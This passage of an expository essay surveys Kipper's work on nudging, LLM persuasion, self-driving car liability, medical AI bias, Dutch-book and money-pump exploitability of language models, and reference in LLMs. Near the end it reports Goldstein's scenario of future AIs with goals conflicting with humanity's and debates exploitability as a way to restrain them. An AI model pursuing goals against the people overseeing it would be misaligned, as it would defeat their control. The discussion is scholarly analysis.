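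Six months later the same journal published a reply by Maier and colleagues called *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Researchers tend to publish the experiments that worked and not the others, so the average of published results is too high. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for public bodies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

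Small effects hardly suggest a threat to freedom, but they can be worth having if a reminder costs almost nothing. Gavi, the international vaccine organisation, reports that many clinicians have embraced nudges for things like flu shots.

These averages don't refute Kipper, though, because they come from nudges that mostly treated everyone alike, and his worry is about individualized ones. A message that made half of all people 10 percentage points more likely to save and the other half 10 points less likely would have no effect on average. But a system that knew which people were in the first half, and sent the message only to them, would have a strong nudge. Maier and colleagues did find that effects varied a lot between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. Whether anyone can predict which nudge works on whom is an empirical question.

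Experiments on feeds come closer to what Kipper has in mind, and their results are mixed. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days, moving hostile partisan posts up or down. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) gave almost 5,000 X users either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction on some issues, but switching it off did not move them back, apparently because users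 kept following the new accounts they had added.

That last result is the most worrying for freedom, since it suggests that the effect of a nudge can outlast the system that delivered it. But the shifts are modest, and nobody has yet shown large-scale nudging in Kipper's full sense. The experiments also lasted weeks, while people use feeds for years, so they neither show nor rule out a large cumulative effect.

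### Persuasion by language models

Chatbots that argue with people have larger effects. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a topic for about ten minutes with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement, with a wide uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. Without them, it had no clear advantage.

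Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much bigger test, with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 26 if they had disagreed at the start. Personalization added less than one point on average. Training the models specifically to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, and instructing them well raised it by up to 27%. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

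This is mostly not nudging. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses nudging as working through people's dispositions to decide by particular heuristics (mental shortcuts), and he examines the worry that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well. An argument with evidence appeals to that ability, and the listener can check the evidence and reject it. If she changes her mind because the evidence is good, her control over her actions is intact and arguably better than before. So we can't simply count the 26 points as support for Kipper's premise.

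The distinction is hard to draw in practice. A false statistic looks like a reason but gives the listener nothing sound to reason with. A chatbot that says only true things still has to choose which to mention, when and in what order, which is also choice architecture. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day about money, health and politics may get good arguments and steady nudging in the same conversation, with no easy way to tell them apart.

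### Self-driving cars

Unlike a nudge, which leaves the choice to a person, a self-driving car takes over the choice, so someone has to answer for what the car does. Kipper contributed the chapter *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* to a 2022 collection on ethics and technology. The cases discussed here come from the wider debate.

Much of that debate has been about crashes in which the car must hit one person or another. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, collected almost 40 million answers to such dilemmas online. One preference they found was for saving the young over the old. An ethics commission appointed by the German government had already rejected any distinction by age or sex in such cases. But cars seldom face a clear choice between two victims. They constantly make smaller decisions about risk, like how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is in the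 next lane, and engineers have to settle these in advance for every road the car will use.

Responsibility became a practical question in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off when the computer was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but she had no say in the software or the brakes. If society wants companies to build safer cars, it will probably need liability rules that also cover the people who make those decisions.

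### Medicine and biased data

Doctors are in a similar position when they rely on a program they didn't build. Kipper was the fifth of six authors of *Artificial Intelligence and Orthopaedics*, a review for surgeons by Myers, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), so the review is weak evidence of his own views. They report that AI is already used in image recognition, risk prediction, clinical decisions and payment models adjusted to the patient. They urge surgeons to take ownership of the technology, but leave open whether it is clinically better than traditional statistics. That caution is still justified. When Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, reviewed 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics, most of the evidence still came from retrospective studies of images, which test a program on old scans and can't show that patients do better when surgeons use it.

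In the short 2020 piece *What ethical limitations are associated with artificial intelligence?*, the magazine *Orthopedics Today* put the same question to Kipper and the physician Tighe. Tighe writes that from one perspective AI is a tool, no more ethical or unethical than a mallet. Kipper expects major advances in diagnosis, prognosis and drug development, then discusses privacy and bias. He says that if women or ethnic minorities are underrepresented in the training data, the AI is likely to make systematic mistakes about them. He adds that a single bias can do immense harm because one algorithm can handle any number of cases.

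For example, suppose a program learns from 900 men and 100 women, and is right about 95% of men and 70% of women. Tested on a similar group, it scores 92.5%, which sounds fine. If hospitals then use it on a million patients, half of them women, it will be wrong about 25,000 men and 150,000 women, more people than a biased doctor could reach in a lifetime. The British Orthopaedic Association (2026) warns surgeons that AI tools have disadvantaged underrepresented groups, and that high overall accuracy can hide poor predictions of rare but serious events. If a complication affects one patient in a thousand, a program that always predicts "no complication" is 99.9% accurate but useless, because it misses every patient who has the complication.

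People may also trust a machine more than they should. In the University of Rochester interview, Kipper said that one would think machines are neutral, "or even beautifully objective", but that they are also products of the information they get. According to the University of Rochester's *Newsletter No. 56* (2023), he and his colleague Jon Herington set up a group of ethics courses whose topics now include bias in algorithms.

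More representative data would not fix every case of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, the program rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The data included plenty of Black patients, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

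This case also bears on Kipper's claim that bias is hard to detect, and so to eliminate, when nobody understands how an AI reaches its decisions. He adds that there may be no permanent solution, since more powerful AIs will probably be more complex. He may be right that AIs will remain hard to explain, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias without knowing how the program worked inside, by comparing its scores with patients' actual health. An auditor can also give a program the same patient twice, changing only the recorded sex, and see whether the answer changes. That test can't be run on a doctor, who will remember the first patient. Auditors do need hospitals and vendors to give them access to the program and the medical records.

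Despite the dangers he lists, Kipper concludes in the magazine that human judgment is also flawed and often biased, and that it can be highly beneficial for AI to aid or sometimes even replace it. A fair assessment of a diagnostic program would therefore compare it, group by group, with the doctors who would otherwise make the decision, not with a perfect judge.

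## Language models: exploitable judgments and the question of meaning

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps: Rectifying Vulnerabilities in LLMs through Rationality* (2025), Kipper, Alina Chadwick and Anson Kahng discuss how people can exploit language models that act on someone's behalf, for example in automated negotiation. Such a model has to judge how likely things are and choose between options. If its judgments or choices are inconsistent, someone can take money from it without knowing anything it doesn't.

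To prevent this, the authors add a component they call a rationality layer. The paper's abstract outlines the method but reports no test results. The worked examples below are not the authors' own.

### Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of no rain. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 55 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.15, and exactly one will pay $1, so the model loses 15 cents whether or not it rains.

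This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to someone given their stated probabilities but together guarantee them a loss. The economist Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* why Dutch books are such a good test of consistency. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a Dutch book exists if and only if the stated probabilities are jointly inconsistent. A search for Dutch books therefore finds any inconsistency without requiring anyone to wait for the outcomes.

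A money pump does the same with preferences. Suppose an AI agent that books hotels prefers the Astoria to the Bristol, the Bristol to the Central, and the Central to the Astoria. It holds a reservation at the Astoria. Because it prefers the Central, it pays a reseller $5 to switch. It then pays $5 to move to the Bristol, and another $5 to move back to the Astoria. It has the same room as before and $15 less, and the reseller can repeat the trades. Gustafsson (2022) uses a similar series of trades to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

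### Goldstein's argument that language models can't be fully coherent

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that these failures follow from how language models work. A model either picks the most likely answer or draws one at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Goldstein argues that the most likely answer to a question about chances is not the same as a sensible estimate of the chance.

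In his example, a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about two events that can't both happen. The events could be Smith winning an election and Jones winning it, with other candidates also running.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Smith wins | Jones wins | Either wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

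Each hypothesis is consistent, since the last column is the sum of the two before it. Suppose someone asks the model three separate questions, and it gives the most likely answer each time. It answers 30% for Smith and 40% for Jones, because the first hypothesis has more support than hypothesis 2 or 3 alone. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both put the chance of either winning at 30%, and together they have 60% of the model's confidence. So the model answers 30% for "either", although it has just given Jones alone 40%.

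If each bet pays $100, the model would buy the Smith bet for $30, buy the Jones bet for $40, and sell the "either" bet for $30, paying $40 more than it receives. It would lose that $40 whatever the outcome, because it collects $100 and owes $100 if Smith or Jones wins, and collects and owes nothing if neither does.

A person with the same doubts could avoid this by averaging the probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by her confidence in that hypothesis. She would give Smith 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21%, Jones 25%, and either of them 46%, which is the sum of the two.

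Goldstein makes the same argument about preferences. Suppose a model has 40% confidence in the hotel ranking Astoria, Bristol, Central, and 20% in each of Bristol, Central, Astoria; Central, Astoria, Bristol; and Central, Bristol, Astoria. If someone offers it two hotels at a time, it picks the Astoria over the Bristol, the Bristol over the Central and the Central over the Astoria, each with a probability of 60%. Each ranking is consistent, but its choices are circular. According to Goldstein, drawing answers at random makes things worse, because the model may then answer from different rankings at different times.

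The argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect meaning, so that its confidence in "yes" to a question matches its confidence in "no" to the opposite question. It also assumes that the model is uncertain which answer to give. In the election example, there would be no contradiction if the model first calculated the average of 21% and then put nearly all its confidence in the answer "21%".

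Goldstein considers this way out and replies that training penalizes extreme confidence, and that what people write about likelihoods varies as much as what they write about anything else. That is a good reason to expect some incoherence from a model trained only to predict text, but a weaker one for models that have had further training and reason step by step before they answer. A model that has just calculated a sum doesn't have to spread its confidence over several totals. The same could be true when it has calculated a probability, so "never" seems too strong.

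Goldstein also limits the claim to cases where each question starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model has access to its earlier answers, and he accepts that a very powerful model could keep its later answers consistent with them.

### The rationality layer

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper suggest treating incoherence as an aggregation problem, the problem of combining many opinions into one. A model that gives different answers on different occasions resembles a group whose members disagree. Goldstein's hotel example is a well-known voting puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Even if every voter ranks the options consistently, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper therefore borrow from social choice theory, which studies voting rules, and from social epistemology, which studies, among other things,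 how groups form judgments.

For probabilities, the layer samples the model's answers many times and derives coherent probabilities from them. The simplest way would be to average the answers. In the election example, the averages would be 21%, 25% and 46%, the same as the careful person's. But averages can still be incoherent. If a model always answers "60%" for rain and "55%" for no rain, the averages add up to 115%. The layer would then need a further step, such as dividing each average by their total, which gives about 52% and 48%.

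For preferences, the layer uses a voting rule that repeatedly finds maximum cuts in the pairwise majority graph. This graph has a point for each option, and an arrow from one option to another if most of the sampled answers rank the first higher. A maximum cut divides the options into two groups so that as many arrows as possible run between them. On the most natural reading, the rule counts arrows from an upper group to a lower one, ranks the whole upper group above the lower, and then divides each group in the same way.

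Suppose there are five hotels. The Astoria, Bristol and Central form a circle, but each of them beats the Dorset and the Excelsior, and the Dorset beats the Excelsior. If we put the first three above the last two, six arrows point down from the upper group to the lower, and no other division gets more than five. The first cut therefore separates the good hotels from the bad ones, and the circle affects only the order among the top three.

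To break the circle, the rule has to overrule at least one majority, and the sizes of the majorities can help it choose which. If nine of ten answers prefer the Astoria to the Bristol, seven of ten the Bristol to the Central, and six of ten the Central to the Astoria, it makes sense to overrule the last and rank them Astoria, Bristol, Central. The authors say that the layer resolves circles in an explainable way, and here one could show the user which votes it overruled and how close they were. In Goldstein's example, however, all three majorities are 60 to 40, so the votes give no reason to overrule one rather than another. The layer can still produce a ranking that nobody can pump, but the order will be partly arbitrary.

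The layer also has to compare all the options at once or store its earlier rankings. If it compared the Astoria with the Bristol on Monday, the Bristol with the Central on Tuesday and the Central with the Astoria on Wednesday, and took the majority each time, it would reproduce the circle. Finding the best cut gets harder as options are added, because there are $2^n - 2$ ways to split $n$ options into an upper and a lower group. Ten options allow 1,022 splits and thirty allow more than a billion, though a program doesn't always have to check every one.

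This doesn't refute Goldstein, because his claim is about what a next-word predictor does by itself, and the layer doesn't change the predictor. Andrews classes the method as post-processing of the model's outputs, which seems right. But someone who relies on an AI agent to spend money cares whether the whole system can be exploited, and that system isn't just a next-word predictor.

The layer helps less with Goldstein's other concern, whether language models have beliefs and desires. He argues that people act on an estimate of how attractive each action is, whereas a model generates text according to its probabilities. Counting the model's answers produces a consistent ranking, but that ranking still comes from those probabilities.

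### How incoherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning from 15 language models. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Each question went into a new conversation. They then computed the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes:

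$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and otherwise 0. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the highest profit in the worst outcome. In the rain example, a profit of 15 cents on two $1 bets is 0.075 per dollar. This is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, since lowering both by 7.5 percentage points gives 52.5% and 47.5%.

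The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. In one of its worse cases, one model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% instead of 78.33% to the two ranges combined.

Andrews and Sarkar ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks from the user, even one about a phone battery being at 70%, usually made the model less coherent and could raise its incoherence about tenfold. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, incoherence fell to roughly what rounding would cause. This supports Goldstein's view that a model can be coherent within a single conversation.

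Another result is a problem for both Goldstein's explanation and the rationality layer. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so its incoherence can't come mainly from having several competing answers, the cause Goldstein describes. Averaging its answers helped only modestly because they varied so little. For a model like this, the layer's benefit would have to come from correcting the probabilities rather than sampling them. This is only one model, though, and Andrews and Sarkar had picked it partly because it seemed unusually coherent.

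Evidence about preferences is thinner. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) describes choice experiments with ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Their preferences generally weren't circular, and the exceptions were all versions trained for chat or for following instructions. These results don't refute Goldstein's argument, which requires only that some circular preferences exist, but a reseller might have to search for a while to find them.

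Models can also do some of the rationality layer's work themselves. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models revise their probabilities correctly when they receive new evidence. The models generally failed without step-by-step reasoning, but did far better when they could reason and run code. Filbry and colleagues conclude that special software for updating a model's beliefs may become unnecessary. A separate rationality layer might also become unnecessary, since a model that can run code could sample its own answers and correct them.

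A third option is to train models to be coherent in the first place. Andrews proposes penalizing a model according to how exploitable its answers are, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns Dutch books into a training objective. Andrews also warns that coherence isn't enough, because a perfectly consistent model could have terrible goals. It could also be consistently wrong about the weather.

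### A hazard or a safeguard?

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper regard exploitability as a growing safety problem because people increasingly use language models as agents for real tasks. Goldstein sees it as an opportunity. He imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at everything, control large resources, and have goals that conflict with ours. People could then offer these AIs one losing trade after another until the AIs had little left. He thinks this could work even if the AIs knew what was happening. He also suggests short conversations may be safer, because a model's preferences could settle during a long one and become harder to exploit.

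These views partly concern different situations, since the authors worry about criminals robbing a useful agent, while Goldstein is concerned with how people could restrain a dangerous one. But developers can't easily keep a weakness that only the right people can exploit. Any company whose agents handle money has a reason to remove it, and would probably do so long before 2040.

The rationality layer also counts against Goldstein's proposal. If three researchers can design a program that makes a language model's choices consistent, an AI that outperforms people at everything could write one too. It could also keep a list of past trades, or stop trading with people who wanted to ruin it. Exploitability is a real disadvantage for weak agents, but it would be a poor defence against a strong one, so the authors seem to have the stronger case.

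Both views assume that an incoherent agent is exploitable, which many philosophers dispute. De Finetti's theorem proves that a losing set of bets exists, but not that anyone will accept it. A chatbot that says "60%" and "55%" but never bets loses nothing. The hotel agent could keep its circular preferences and avoid exploitation by following the rule "never pay to go back to a hotel I have already given up". *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that a famous theorem on rational preferences doesn't mention exploitation, so showing that incoherent agents are exploitable requires a further argument.

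Replying to some of these objections in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson grants that an agent with foresight can avoid the standard money pump, but argues that other versions still work against such an agent and that sticking to a plan brings its own problems. Even so, whether a particular AI agent will lose money depends on what it is allowed to trade, what it remembers and whether it can refuse. A fraudster might also find it easier to lie to the agent about the hotel, and coherent preferences wouldn't protect it from that.

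### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

So far we have assumed that when a model answers "60%", its answer is about rain. Whether a model's words are about anything is a separate and equally disputed question. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes over what these models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Kipper published an essay titled "Wir müssen über Sprachmodelle reden" ("We Need to Talk About Language Models") in 2023, but his most relevant argument here is in a paper on reference that he wrote with the philosopher Zeynep Soysal.

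They defend descriptivism, the view that a word refers to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it. On a simple version, "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, because that is what most people who know the name believe about him. Saul Kripke objected that if an unknown man called Schmidt had really proved the theorem and Gödel had stolen it, people who said "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, not Schmidt. He suggested instead that someone first gives a thing its name and others then pass the name on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from.

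Kipper and Soysal argue that Kripke's own commitments lead back to descriptivism. They attribute two principles to him and to other prominent opponents of the view:

1. When speakers have certain intentions, these are enough to determine and explain what a word refers to.
2. Whenever anything determines or explains what a word refers to, certain speaker intentions must be present.

Together, the principles make intentions both sufficient and necessary. This leads to descriptivism. Suppose a speaker who says "Gödel" intends to refer to whoever her teachers were referring to. Her intention then contains a description, "the person my teachers called Gödel", which Gödel fits even if he stole the theorem. The chain from speaker to speaker still matters, but only because her intention picks it out.

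An opponent could reply that intentions needn't describe anything. When I point at a dog and call it Rex, I seem to intend *that dog*, not whatever fits some description. The opponent then has to explain what makes my intention about that dog, and appealing to a further intention would raise the same question again. Kipper and Soysal claim that both principles are very plausible and that giving up either would have serious drawbacks, but not that the principles are beyond doubt.

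The implication for language models is inferred from their argument and isn't stated in the abstract. If the second principle is true and applies to machines, a model's words can refer in their own right only if the model has intentions, and Goldstein's doubts about whether models have beliefs and desires also apply to intentions. Koch is more optimistic in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* and gives a Kripkean argument that language models' words do refer. On a causal picture, a model learns "Gödel" from text by people whose use of the name goes back to Gödel, so the model could inherit the reference as a student does. But Kripke's student also intends to use the name as her teachers did. A defender of the causal view therefore has to find something in the model that plays the role of this intention, or deny that anything needs to, which means rejecting the second principle. Even if the model's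 words don't refer in their own right, a reader can still use them to talk about Gödel, just as she can use a sentence that the wind happened to trace in the sand.
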